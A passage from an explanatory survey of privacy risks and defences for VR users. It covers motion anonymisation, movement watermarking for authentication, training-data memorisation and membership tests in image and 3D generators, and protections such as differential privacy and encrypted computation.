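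The recordings came from a leaderboard. Disguising movements during the game would not work well there, because the leaderboard needs the originals to check that a score is genuine, and a player who could alter her movements might give herself a longer reach. Ibragimov and Ragan therefore assume that a trusted leaderboard checks the original recording and publishes only an altered copy. This protects players from people who download recordings, but not from the leaderboard's operator.

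### How deep motion masking separates action from identity

Deep motion masking, presented in 2023, learned which parts of a movement to change. The researchers first trained two comparison models on Beat Saber recordings. Each model turns 30 seconds of movement into a list of 256 numbers, and movements whose lists are close together count as similar.

The first model learned to compare actions. Its training pairs always came from two different players, on either the same game level or different ones, so it could not rely on identity and had to learn what the players were doing. The second model learned to compare people. Its pairs always came from different levels, played by either one person or two, so it had to ignore the action. On new pairs, the action model was right 99.4% of the time and the identity model 92.8%.

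A third model, the anonymiser, receives a movement and 32 random numbers and produces an altered movement. The researchers trained it with three goals:

- The action model should find the altered movement close to the original.
- Two movements by one person, altered with the same random numbers, should look like the same person to the identity model.
- Two movements by one person, altered with different random numbers, should look like different people.

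The headset would draw new random numbers at the start of each session and keep them until the session ends. Nadia would then move like the same stranger all evening and like a different one the next day.

The final model, the normaliser, removes jitter that the anonymiser adds. It learned to bring altered movements closer to the originals, but it does not undo the disguise because it never receives the random numbers. It can remove only distortions that are predictable without them, and an attacker could remove those too. The whole process uses only past frames and added less than a millisecond of delay.

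In the test with 1,000 players, three recognition models identified 90.3% to 96.5% of undisguised players. With masking, oblivious attackers identified 1.5% to 3.7% of players, and adaptive attackers identified 0.1% to 3.5%. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

The masked movements also looked natural. The researchers asked 182 people, 149 of whom had played Beat Saber for at least 100 hours, to find the altered recording in a set of four. They picked masked recordings only slightly more often than unaltered controls, which they picked 18% of the time. In a simulation, masking moved the point where a player's sword cut a block by 6.5 cm on average and changed the final score by 0.7%. Errors of that size hardly matter to a spectator but could be unacceptable in remote surgery or competitive play. For such uses, the researchers suggested sending viewers a masked stream and handling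 precise data through a separate, protected channel.

The low identification rates depend on a limit the researchers placed on their adaptive attacker, which trained on only one session of masked movements per player. They reasoned that an attacker could not otherwise tell which masked sessions belonged to the same person. But an attacker who had undisguised recordings of Nadia could run them through the public code many times, with new random numbers each time, and learn what stays the same. The 2023 experiments did not test this attack, and they covered only Beat Saber. The method also has no mathematical guarantee.

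A computer could also tell masked movements from ordinary ones with almost 100% accuracy. If Nadia were the only regular visitor who used masking, the masking alone would identify her. Masking protects people better when many of them use it.

The researchers also argued that hiding someone's identity makes guesses about her age or health less harmful, because an attacker can no longer connect them to her. This holds for a profile built up over months. The argument is less convincing when a virtual shop guesses during a visit that a customer is anxious and immediately changes its sales pitch, since the shop doesn't need her name to do this.

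### An attacker who trains on the disguise

In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) tested a new anonymiser against the stronger attacker that the 2023 experiments left out. This attacker runs labelled, undisguised recordings of each person through the anonymiser and trains on the output.

MIRAGE works on whole-body skeletons, which record the positions of 25 joints. For each frame sₜ it releases

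ŝₜ = sₜ + β·δₜ

where δₜ is a correction that a neural network computes from the current and past frames, and β sets its strength. During training, the network tries to fool models that recognise people while helping models that recognise actions. Unlike deep motion masking, MIRAGE uses no random numbers, so the same movement always gets the same disguise.

The main test used depth-camera recordings of 40 people, so random guessing would identify the right person 2.5% of the time. Carr and colleagues compared MIRAGE with a method by Moon and colleagues, which corrects each frame without using earlier ones, and with DisentangledTMR, which transfers the movement to another person's skeleton. The table shows results for one type of recognition model. The last column shows how much of the action is preserved, as measured by a model trained on the disguised data.

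| Disguise | Oblivious attacker identifies | Retrained attacker identifies | Actions recognised after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| DisentangledTMR | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

The strongest attacker that Carr and colleagues trained against MIRAGE identified 49.3% of clips, and they write that MIRAGE reduces identity leakage but "does not anonymize". Testing only an oblivious attacker would have made MIRAGE look like the best choice and suggested that it removes most of the risk. Transferring movement to another skeleton hid people better. The most successful attack on this method identified 22.1%, which is a fairer measure of its risk than the 12.2% from a weaker attack, because a sensible attacker would use whichever worked best. The transfer also lost much of the action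 and needs the complete clip, so it suits stored recordings but not live avatars. Random noise of 5 cm neither hid identity well nor preserved the action. An oblivious attacker still identified 21.8% of clips, while an existing action-recognition model recognised only 7.3% of actions.

MIRAGE also moved each joint by 21 cm on average, enough to make an avatar miss a handshake. Existing action-recognition software, trained only on undisguised data, recognised only 37% of actions in MIRAGE's output. Developers of a game that responds to gestures would probably have to retrain its software before it could accept movements disguised by MIRAGE.

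The risk also varies widely between people, so Nadia could not tell from an average whether she would be among the most exposed. None of the 12 oblivious attackers recognised the typical person in more than 2.2% of clips, but one recognised the most exposed person in 43.9%. The same two people were the most exposed for seven of the 12 attackers.

Carr and colleagues did not test deep motion masking, so these results don't show how it would perform against the same attacker. The two studies also used different sensors, activities and group sizes. It is also unclear how well *Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026), which uses large pretrained motion models to keep disguised full-body movement looking natural, would perform against this attacker. Carr and colleagues cite a reported identification accuracy of 10% for it but did not include it in their comparison.

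### Synthetic people made from real movements

Researchers who need motion data could also share recordings of people who do not exist. Wang (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, created such recordings from a public dataset of people who assembled construction toys in virtual reality. The method pairs two people of the same gender and splits their recordings into small steps, such as attaching a part. It stretches or compresses time within each step so that the movements line up, and then averages the positions:

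synthetic position = ½ · (position of A) + ½ · (position of B)

It averages the rotations and the length of each step in a similar way. Wang released 100 synthetic recordings made from 100 real participants.

The test measured whether a recognition model would identify the synthetic people as distinct individuals. In a mixed group of 100 real and synthetic people, the model identified people with 92% and 91% accuracy on two assembly tasks, compared with 93% and 94% in a group of 100 real people. It misidentified synthetic people as one of the two real people they were made from in 1.5% to 6.9% of cases, and real people as a synthetic person made from them in 1.0% to 3.5%.

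Wang aimed to make datasets larger. The model rarely confused a synthetic person with her sources, but this is weak evidence of privacy because it was trained to recognize each synthetic person as a separate individual, not to find her sources. An attacker could instead search for the pair of real people whose averaged movements best match hers. An attacker who already had one source's recording could even estimate the other's positions by doubling the synthetic positions and subtracting the known ones, if the timing could be realigned. This matters little for the released data, because the original recordings are already public, but it would matter if a company published only blends and described them as anonymous.

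### How MoSign lets an anonymous user prove who she is

A good disguise also hides Nadia from her friends. If she moves like a new stranger every evening, her friend Omar can't tell whether the robot avatar in front of him is the person he met yesterday. She could log in under a known username, but everyone in the room would see it. A cryptographic login could identify her only to Omar, but it would prove who opened the session, not who is controlling the avatar now.

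Another option is to place a watermark, a hidden signal that a suitable detector can read, in the movements themselves. But if the watermark stayed the same, anyone could record Nadia's avatar and play the movements back to impersonate her. *MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the watermark every ten seconds and tying it to a challenge from the person who checks it.

Nadia and Omar must first share a secret key, k. Their devices then go through these steps:

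1. Omar's device sends a nonce r, a random number that it never uses again. Both devices also count ten-second periods, called epochs, on a shared clock. The current epoch is e.
2. Nadia's device computes a 30-bit message from the key, the epoch, the nonce and a label for the app and the verifier. It uses HMAC, a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the key.
3. An error-correcting code expands the message to 63 bits. The added bits are redundant, so a decoder could recover the message even if any six of the 63 were wrong.
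4. The device repeats the 63 bits about four times to fill 256 places. It then flips some of them according to a keystream, a second random-looking sequence computed from the same key, epoch and nonce.
5. A motion autoencoder splits Nadia's movement into a content latent, which describes what she does over time, and a style latent of 256 numbers. The device throws away the style and writes a new one. Each new number has a random size taken from a bell curve, and its sign carries one bit. If the size is 0.8, for example, a 1 becomes +0.8 and a 0 becomes −0.8. The decoder combines the new style with the old content to produce the movement that everyone sees.

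Omar's device checks the movement by using a neural network to estimate the 256 signs. It then uses the key to undo the flips and adds up the copies of each bit, so scattered errors tend to cancel. Because the device has the key, epoch and nonce, it can compute the 63 bits Nadia should have sent and count how many match.

With the wrong key, each bit has an even chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 63 × ½ = 31.5, with a standard deviation of √(63 × ½ × ½), or about 4. Che and colleagues require at least 47 matches for a single reading, which a wrong key would reach by chance about once in 17,000 tries. When measured, wrong keys averaged 31.51 matches, while genuine movements scored about 61.7 when the reader received the motion data directly.

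Verification is hardest when the verifier sees only the avatar on a screen. Che and colleagues rendered marked movements as video, used software to find the body's joints in each frame and reconstructed the movement in 3D. An ordinary reconstruction program lost the signal completely because it pulls movements towards typical ones and discards small deviations. A reader trained for this purpose and given the key recovered 81% of the bits, or about 51 of 63. This result is nearly five standard deviations above chance but only four matches above the threshold. If errors were independent, roughly nine in ten readings would pass. The full system can also combine evidence from several two-second stretches, so one bad reading doesn't have to lock Nadia out.

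Replaying a recording of someone's movements rarely fools the verifier. Suppose Mallory records Nadia's avatar and plays the movements to Omar the next day. Omar's device has sent a new nonce and now checks for different bits, so the recording should match only about half of them. In a test of 10,056 such replays, the verifier accepted one. Joining pieces of several old recordings didn't help either.

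A recording replayed within the same session can work until it is 20 seconds old, because the verifier also accepts the previous and next epochs to allow for clocks that are out of sync. If Omar's device reused a nonce in the same epoch, old recordings would work again. Mallory could also relay Nadia's movements as she makes them, and MoSign offers no guarantee against this.

Attackers can also guess repeatedly, altering the movement each time. Their success rate rose from 0.024% with one attempt to 1.7% with 64. The verifier therefore has to limit the number of attempts, as a login page does.

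People without the key can't see the signal because the signs look random to them and change every epoch. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical, so giving random signs to numbers drawn from it doesn't change their distribution. The marked style therefore has the same distribution as a new style that carries no message. Shown one marked and one unmarked movement, a trained detector picked the marked one 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When Che and colleagues kept the same signs in every epoch, a detector could find the mark almost perfectly after seeing a few clips from the same user.

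The unmarked movements in this comparison had also passed through the autoencoder and received a random style. An observer therefore can't tell whether Nadia is sending a signal, but might still be able to tell that software has processed her movements, because the autoencoder makes them less smooth. Their average jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, rose from 38.9 to 138.4 m/s³ without a signal and to 153.3 with one. To blend in, Nadia would need other users to run the same autoencoder without sending a signal.

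MoSign does not remove identity from the content latent, so Nadia still needs an anonymiser. Che and colleagues tested MoSign with deep motion masking on 1,000 users from a public collection of headset recordings. An attacker identified 88.4% of the undisguised users, 3.4% after masking and 2.4% after masking and signing. The autoencoder alone brought the rate down to 2.6%, so the signal made almost no difference. The reader with the key still recovered 98.7% of the bits. The attack followed the 2023 evaluation of deep motion masking, so the test doesn't show how well the combination would work against an attacker with many masked sessions of the same person.

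### What stands in the way of using it

The largest obstacle to live use is delay. The autoencoder needs a whole epoch of movement before it can write the signal, so Nadia's avatar would move 9.8 seconds behind her. Shorter epochs would cut the delay to two seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, but that is still too long for a conversation or a game of catch. The computation itself takes a few thousandths of a second on a powerful graphics chip. Che and colleagues suggest that an encoder using only past frames could remove the wait, but they have not built one.

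The shared key also limits what the proof can show. Omar can link all the sessions in which Nadia signs for him, and anyone who steals her key can pass as her. Omar could also produce a signed movement himself, so he can't use a recording to prove to a third person that she was there. Che and colleagues designed it this way because a proof that anyone could check would let Omar expose her. But it also makes MoSign a poor source of evidence in a harassment complaint, where a moderator may need proof that others can verify. If a platform required everyone to sign and kept the keys, it could recognise each user in every session despite the disguise.

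An attacker who can alter Nadia's movement data on its way to Omar can also damage the signal. This can stop her from proving who she is, but it doesn't let the attacker impersonate her.

All of these tests used existing recordings. Most came from HumanML3D, a collection of full-body motion-capture data, while the test with deep motion masking used head and hand recordings from headsets. The reader still worked on two other motion collections, but the autoencoder made the figures drift about two metres from their true positions, so a new kind of activity would require retraining. The video test used computer-rendered bodies, and Che and colleagues leave realistic clothing, heavier obstruction and ordinary footage for later work. They ran no user study, so nobody has yet measured whether people in a virtual world would notice or tolerate the rougher movements.

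## Can user data leak out of the models trained on it?

To make Nadia's avatar, a company received photographs of her face from several angles. Suppose it also used them to train the model that makes avatars for everyone else. The photographs could then leak in three ways:

- *Reproduction.* The model draws Nadia's face, or a near copy of it, for a stranger.
- *Membership.* A test shows that her photographs were in the training data, even if the model never draws her.
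- *Exposure by the provider.* Someone gets the stored photographs, prompts or conversations from the company itself, for example through a break-in.

The mere fact that a person's data was used to train a model can be sensitive. If a clinic trained an avatar model only on its patients, a test proving that Nadia's face was in the training data would reveal that she was a patient. But the same test could help her catch a company that had used her pictures without permission.

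### Why generators copy

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, could reproduce some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions. Such copies were rare. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) reused 74 of them, a tiny fraction of the billions of images in the training collection. Models trained on small collections can copy a far larger share of their images. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) cites a study in which a model trained on a small set of blood-vessel images leaked 59% of them, and one trained on a larger set of knee scans leaked 33%.

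Copying follows from what diffusion training rewards. The model sees a noisy example y = a·x + b·n and has to work out which part is noise, which amounts to guessing the clean example x. If the training set contains x₁, x₂ and so on, the guess with the lowest average error is

best guess = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − a·xᵢ|² / 2b²)

When b is large, the guess blends many examples. As b shrinks towards the end of generation, almost all the weight moves to the nearest training example, and the output converges to it. A model that did its training task perfectly would therefore produce only training examples. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites theoretical work that reaches this conclusion for models with high capacity, and experiments in which diffusion models exposed more training data than generative adversarial networks. Real models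 produce new images because they don't reach the perfect solution. More training and a larger model bring them closer to it, while a larger training set is harder to fit exactly.

### Measuring copies among 3D shapes

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, studied whether generators of 3D objects also copy their training data. To find the training shape closest to a generated one, they first compared seven distance measures on 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables, and checked by eye whether the training shape each measure picked was a near copy. Light Field Distance, a method from 2003, picked near copies most often. It draws an object's silhouette from 10 viewpoints, turns each outline into a list of numbers, and adds up the differences between two objects' lists.

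A small distance does not prove copying, because two ordinary dining chairs look alike anyway. Pu and colleagues therefore compared generated shapes with held-out shapes, which are real objects missing from the training data. They measured how far each shape in both groups was from its nearest training shape. With m generated and n held-out shapes there are m·n pairs, and U counts the pairs in which the generated shape is farther from the training data. The memorisation score is

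Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A score near zero means that generated shapes are about as close to the training data as new real objects are, and a negative score means they are closer, which is evidence of copying. If there were no real difference, the score would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A high score can mean that the shapes are original or that they are so bad they resemble nothing, so the researchers compared scores only between models of similar quality in their own experiments.

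They tested existing models with 100 generated and 100 held-out shapes, once for chairs alone and once for each model's whole training set.

| Model | Score on chairs | Score on whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, no labels | −7.02 | not tested |
| LAS-Diffusion, class labels | −4.93 | 0.46 |
| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 | not tested |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 | 1.07 |
| Michelangelo | 9.25 | −0.33 |
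| Trellis, small | not tested | −0.67 |
| Trellis, large | not tested | −1.57 |
| Trellis, extra large | not tested | −2.19 |

A score of −7.02 means the generated chair was closer to the training data in about 79% of pairs. LAS-Diffusion without labels was trained only on chairs, and more than half of the chairs it generated were near copies of training chairs. Trellis, a newer model trained on about 500,000 objects, mostly made new shapes, although larger versions had lower scores.

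An average score can hide copying. The LAS-Diffusion model with class labels scored 0.46 across all five of its object classes, which looks harmless, but −4.93 on chairs. A few copies among many new shapes are even harder to detect. In a test with 2,500 generated and 2,500 held-out shapes, a model that copied one shape in 100 and was otherwise faultless would score about −0.6, well within the range expected by chance. If the shapes were faces, those copies could still expose 25 people. Users whose faces might be among the copies need a count of copies more than an average. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) proposes such a test for ordinary images, which counts how many separate training images a model reproduces and ignores outputs that merely lean towards the training data.

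### What makes a 3D model copy more or less

Pu and colleagues then trained their own models, changing one thing at a time. The baseline had 323 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 captioned objects in 16 classes. Like many current 3D generators, it was a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder converted each object into a Vecset, a set of 1,024 vectors of 32 numbers each, and the diffusion model learned to generate Vecsets. The researchers prompted the models with training captions and compared 2,500 generated shapes with 2,500 held-out ones.

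After 200,000 training steps, the quality of shapes made from new captions stopped improving, but copying kept increasing. Training for longer than necessary therefore adds privacy risk without improving the shapes.

**Diversity.** The researchers kept the number of objects at 50,000 and spread them over 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes. More classes led to moderately more copying, plausibly because the model had fewer examples of each class from which to learn what chairs or lamps have in common. Each class had about 500 examples on average with 100 classes, compared with about 3,100 with 16. An earlier study of small images had found the opposite effect, but it used at most 2,000 images.

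**Conditioning.** A condition tells the model what to make, such as a class label or a caption. Copying increased when the researchers replaced six broad labels with 16 specific ones, and when captions grew from a phrase to a sentence to a paragraph. This is because the formula for the best guess counts only the training examples that match the condition. If a detailed caption matches only one lamp in the training data, the best guess is that lamp.

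**Guidance.** Generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the estimates:

noise used = estimate without prompt + w · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At a guidance weight (w) of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the model follows it without exaggeration. Copying peaked at w = 3, as it also did in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and in one that used class labels. For the prompt "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base", the distance to the nearest training shape was 3,482 at w = 1, 1,076 at w = 3 and 4,202 at w = 5. Under weak guidance the model hardly followed the caption, so it didn't reproduce the matching training lamp, while under strong guidance it exaggerated one part, such as the base, and lost the rest. Raising w above 3 is therefore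 a poor defence, because it reduces copying by making the model worse at following prompts.

Pu and colleagues also varied the number of lists in each Vecset from 768 to 1,280. Longer sets reduced copying and improved quality, while the autoencoder reconstructed objects about equally well at every length. The researchers did not establish why longer sets helped. Longer descriptions may be harder to memorise, since earlier work found that diffusion models memorise simple data more easily.

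**Rotation.** Before training, the researchers randomly turned each object by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model then needed 350,000 steps instead of 200,000 to reach similar quality, but its score improved from −3.12 to −1.66. They checked for copies in all four directions, so a rotated copy still counted. Rotation may help because similar objects no longer line up, which pushes the model to learn structure that holds from any side. The improvement is smaller than it looks from the scores. With so many samples, −3.12 means that the generated shape was closer in 52.5% of pairs, and −1.66 means 51.4%.

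Images carried a higher risk than 3D shapes. Pu and colleagues rendered one picture of each object and trained an image model on these pictures, using the same captions and basic design as for the 3D model. They then prompted each model with training captions and looked for the training example closest to the output, using the best distance measure for each kind of data. The closest example was the one paired with the caption in 68% of cases for the image model and 46% for the 3D model. A picture contains less information than a whole object, which may make it easier to memorise.

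### Do generated faces belong to real people?

Researchers have studied faces more directly in pictures than in 3D. In *GenEAva*, Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) built a generator of cartoon avatars with 135 facial expressions. They fine-tuned the image model SDXL on 1,080 photographs of faces, used it to generate realistic faces, and turned these into cartoons with a second model, producing a collection of 13,230 avatars.

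To look for copies, they used a face-recognition model that turns each face into a list of numbers. They compared each generated face with every photograph in the added training data and kept the highest similarity score, where 1 means identical lists. They counted a score above 0.68 as the same person. No face passed, and the average highest score was 0.39. They repeated the test with one photograph of each of the 10,177 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures known to be among SDXL's original training data. Again no face passed, and the average was 0.47. Five people also looked at 100 of the closest pairs. Each judged that between one and five pairs showed the same person, and all of those pairs involved a CelebA face.

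This is fairly good evidence that the model did not reproduce the 1,080 added photographs, but the training was very light, with only eight passes over the data. Yu and colleagues also do not report how often two real photographs of one person would score above 0.68, so the threshold may have been too strict and missed some copies. The similarity test used the realistic faces, but the cartoon style offers little protection of its own. When crowd workers compared 945 of the realistic faces with their cartoons, they judged that 93% of the cartoons kept the person's identity.

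A later study, *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such tests depend on the choice of face recogniser. It examined nine collections of synthetic faces, which researchers publish so that others can train face recognition without using real people's faces. With each recogniser's threshold set at a false-accept rate of 0.1%, one matched 0.3% of the faces in a collection called HyperFace to someone in CelebA, while another matched 97.4%. Some apparent leaks could not have been real. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in a collection of 494,000 web photographs, even when the generator had never used that collection. At that false-accept rate, a search this large is almost certain to produce false matches.

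Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore averaged the results of five recognisers and used a rank comparison like the one in the 3D study, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that synthetic people are as similar to their closest real person as real people are to their closest stranger. Three of the nine collections, IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3), scored above 50 against the real people in their generators' training data. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) had earlier reported leaking samples in all six collections it tested, but it looked for the closest individual matches without comparing them with the natural similarity between strangers.

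CemiFace leaked data mainly through the real faces its generator used as references for synthetic identities, and less through its training data. For each synthetic person, five of the 55 published images were plain copies of a real photograph. The score was still 89 without those five, so the generated images also stayed close to the real person. An avatar service could make the same mistake if it used stored customers' faces as starting points for supposedly random avatars.

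### Testing whether a photograph was in the training data

Bohacek and Farid's membership test uses a feature of many image generators that takes a starting picture and a caption and returns a variation, so it needs no access to the model's weights. A strength setting controls how much the variation may differ from the starting picture. At 0 the generator returns the picture unchanged, and at 1 it uses only the caption. Variations tend to stay closer to the starting picture if the model was trained on it.

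The tester generates ten variations of the picture at each of six strengths and measures how different each one looks from the original. The tester then feeds the smallest difference at each strength into a simple statistical model, which predicts whether the picture was in the training data.

In their main experiment, Bohacek and Farid used matched pairs of street photographs from the San Francisco Bay Area. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 more steps on one photograph from each of 100 pairs and kept the others as controls. Their test distinguished training photographs from controls with 85% accuracy. With a false positive rate of 1% among the controls, it still identified 74% of the training photographs. They then applied the same statistical model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 74 images that Carlini and colleagues had extracted. Accuracy rose to 93%, and the test identified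 90% of the training images at the same false positive rate.

Both experiments were easier than a real audit. The street photographs were the last thing the model learned, and there were only 100 of them. The model was already known to copy the 74 extracted images. The controls for those images came from a different generator, DALL-E 2, so part of the 93% could reflect a difference between real and generated pictures. An ordinary photograph that appeared once among billions of training images would probably be harder to detect. The tester also needs the exact picture, a suitable caption and a generator with a strength setting. A new caption weakened the signal but did not remove it. For Midjourney, a commercial generator with a different kind of setting, Bohacek and Farid saw the same pattern in ten images but could not classify individual ones.

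A positive result is more convincing when the photograph was already likely to be in the training data. If Nadia has good reason to suspect a company and puts the chance that it trained on her photograph at 50%, a positive result at the stricter setting raises that to about 99%. If someone scans 100,000 photographs of which only 100 were in the training data, the test would flag 74 of those 100 and 999 of the others, so only 7% of the flagged photographs would have been in the training data.

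### From objects and photographs to users' scans

None of these experiments trained an avatar generator on users' scans and then tried to recover them. The mechanism behind copying is common to all diffusion models, so small datasets, long training and detailed inputs should raise the risk for avatars too. A user's own face is the most detailed input possible, because it matches only that user's scans. But the generator is supposed to draw Nadia when she supplies her face, so that result wouldn't reveal a leak. A useful test would give the model other people's faces, or descriptions such as "woman with short red hair and a scar on her chin", and check whether Nadia appears.

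The numbers from the 3D study do not carry over to avatars. Its training data were everyday objects, and Light Field Distance compares only silhouettes. Two different people's heads can have almost the same outline, and the metric would miss a copied skin texture because texture does not affect the outline. A test for avatars would have to combine shape with face recognition from several angles, and compare the results with the natural similarity between strangers. The membership test would also need a 3D counterpart to the strength setting, and Bohacek and Farid did not try to build one.

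### Defences during training

The table shows which leak each proposed defence can affect.

| Defence | Reproduction | Membership | Exposure by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Reduces it | Little direct effect | None |
| Differentially private training | Limits it | Limits it | None |
| Federated learning | None by itself | None by itself | Keeps raw training data off the server |
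| Encrypted computation | None | None | Hides data during processing |
| On-device processing | None | None | Keeps data off the server |
| Deleting learned data | Aims to stop it | Aims to stop it | None, unless stored copies go too |

Removing duplicates takes the least effort of these defences. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* lists repeated training data among the main causes of copying, along with very specific captions and long training. A developer has to search the data for near-identical items and loses little by dropping them. Avatar data pose a problem that is less common in web images, because they include many views of the same person. Forty photographs of Nadia from different angles are not duplicates, but they teach the model the same face 40 times, and the developer can't keep just one because the model needs several angles to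 learn 3D shape. Pu and colleagues did not test this defence on 3D models. A developer can also look for copying while the model is generating. *Broken Memories* (2026) describes a method for images that detects when generation is drifting towards a memorised picture and corrects it.

Differentially private training is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee against both reproduction and membership tests. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that example. The private version scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit C, adds up the gradients in a batch, and adds random noise in proportion to C before changing the weights. The limit prevents any single photograph from having much influence on the weights, and the noise hides the influence it still has.

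The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues, 2026) reduced this damage by training privately only on a coarse 32-by-32-pixel version of each picture and using a model trained on public images to add the details. The paper measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. On celebrity faces, the method scored 18.2 without privacy, 22.2 at ε = 10 and 39.4 at ε = 1. An older method, DP-LDM, scored 25.9 at ε = 1, which is better, but Bayrooti and colleagues found that it adapted less to the look of the private pictures.

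The loss also depends on what the images are for. In *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), privacy at ε = 10 lowered the images' usefulness, measured by accuracy, by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points on four datasets. Image quality worsened on all four, with FID (where higher is worse) rising in one case from 6.6 to 20.3. Fine visual quality suffers most, and users who want to recognise themselves in their avatars need it.

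The privacy setting that produced acceptable faces, ε = 10, gives a weak guarantee. Differential privacy at that level does not rule out a test that identifies almost every training picture while wrongly flagging only 1% of other pictures. Actual attacks may be much less accurate, but the guarantee does not ensure this. It also covers single photographs rather than people, so to protect a user who appears in 40 photographs, a company would have to limit that user's total contribution, which means more noise or less data.

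*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that private training also becomes computationally demanding as images and models grow, and cites work in which adjusting a small add-on to a pretrained model gave a better balance than retraining the whole model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that starting from a public model helps because the model has less to learn from the private data and so needs less of the privacy budget. These results all concern flat images, and a 3D avatar model would have more to learn from each person.

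Federated learning keeps the raw pictures on users' devices. Each device trains the model on its own pictures and sends only the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them. *F3DGS* (2026) applies this to 3D scenes made of Gaussians, small coloured blobs that a program can draw from any angle. Several devices photograph parts of a place, each adjusts the blobs in its view, and the server merges the results into one scene. It shows that federated training can work with a 3D format also used for avatars, but it models places rather than people. The finished scene is a detailed copy of whatever the cameras captured, so anyone who receives it could look around Nadia's living room without getting her photographs. A shared avatar model trained this way could still memorise faces, and the changes that devices send can carry information about their pictures. Federated learning therefore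 also needs differential privacy, with the same loss of quality, and it makes every headset do part of the training.

### Defences during use, and deletion

Encrypted computation lets a server work on data it cannot read. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CipherDM*, used it for image generation with a method called secret sharing. Nadia's device splits each number x of her input into three random-looking parts:

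x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂

The sum wraps around at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock. Each of three servers receives two of the parts, so none of them can work out x alone. The servers can add two hidden numbers by adding their parts, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. They approximate functions such as exponentials with many additions and multiplications. Nadia's device then combines the parts of the finished image. The scheme also hides the provider's model from Nadia and the servers. It assumes that the servers follow the procedure and that no two of them share what they hold.

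At best, Zhao and colleagues generated one image within 10 minutes. Someone might wait that long for an avatar they will use for a year, but not for a live one, because a headset running at 90 frames a second has about 11 milliseconds for each frame. In *Federated Inference* (2026), secure computation made a small neural network almost 190 times slower even without any network traffic, and going from two to five parties raised the delay from under a second to several seconds. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the exchange between servers by letting a single server compute on encrypted data. However, *PRICE* (2026) describes existing versions as hard to deploy where mobile users need quick answers, even for the simpler task of classifying images. These experiments did not cover avatars or 3D generation. Encryption also does not stop a model from reproducing data it has memorised, because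 the decrypted image is the same one the model would have produced without encryption.

On-device processing avoids both the wait for a server and the need to trust one. But the model must be small enough for a headset's chip and battery, which may make the avatars worse. The studies of memorisation do not measure how much quality would be lost. On-device processing also creates a risk for earlier users because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a provider that wants customers to run its model locally has to give them the weights. If the model memorised other people's scans, anyone with a headset could study those weights without limits on the number of prompts. Several membership tests that Bohacek and Farid compare with their own rely on this kind of access. A company that moves its avatar model onto headsets therefore has more reason to train it privately first.

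The last defence applies if Nadia changes her mind and asks the company to delete her photographs. The company can erase the files, but this does not change the weights of a model that has already learned from them. Retraining the model without her photographs is certain to work, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the existing weights. Yu and colleagues said they would use one to make their avatar model forget faces resembling celebrities, but reported no result. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) takes a related approach for image models, suppressing memorisation in the small parts of the network it identifies as responsible.

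A model may retain a picture even after it has been changed to suppress it. It may stop drawing Nadia in response to one caption but still draw her in response to another, or a membership test may still indicate that it was trained on her picture. The company could run such a test before and after deletion, but a negative result would be weak evidence that the picture had been removed. At its stricter setting, Bohacek and Farid's test missed about a quarter of the pictures that the model had just learned.

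## Can a copied avatar pass for its owner, and how can it be protected?

Suppose Nadia replaces her robot with a photorealistic avatar of herself. An impostor, Mallory, could copy the avatar file and animate the copy somewhere else, for example to try to pass an online face check. He could also break into Nadia's account and control the genuine avatar, so her friends would see her face but his movements. Changing the avatar file can make a copy less useful, but it doesn't show who is controlling the original. Checking the controller's movements can catch an intruder, but only where someone runs the check.

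*Is It Really You?* (Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from early 2024 in which criminals used an AI-generated video of a company executive in a video call to trick an employee into transferring about $25 million. The fraud didn't involve a virtual world, but a realistic avatar could be used for the same kind of deception.

### How a Gaussian avatar works

A Gaussian avatar consists of many small coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. The colour is a short list of numbers called coefficients. The first coefficient for each of red, green and blue sets the base colour, and the rest make the colour vary with the viewing angle, as it does on shiny skin. To draw a pixel, a program sorts the blobs that cover it from front to back and blends them:

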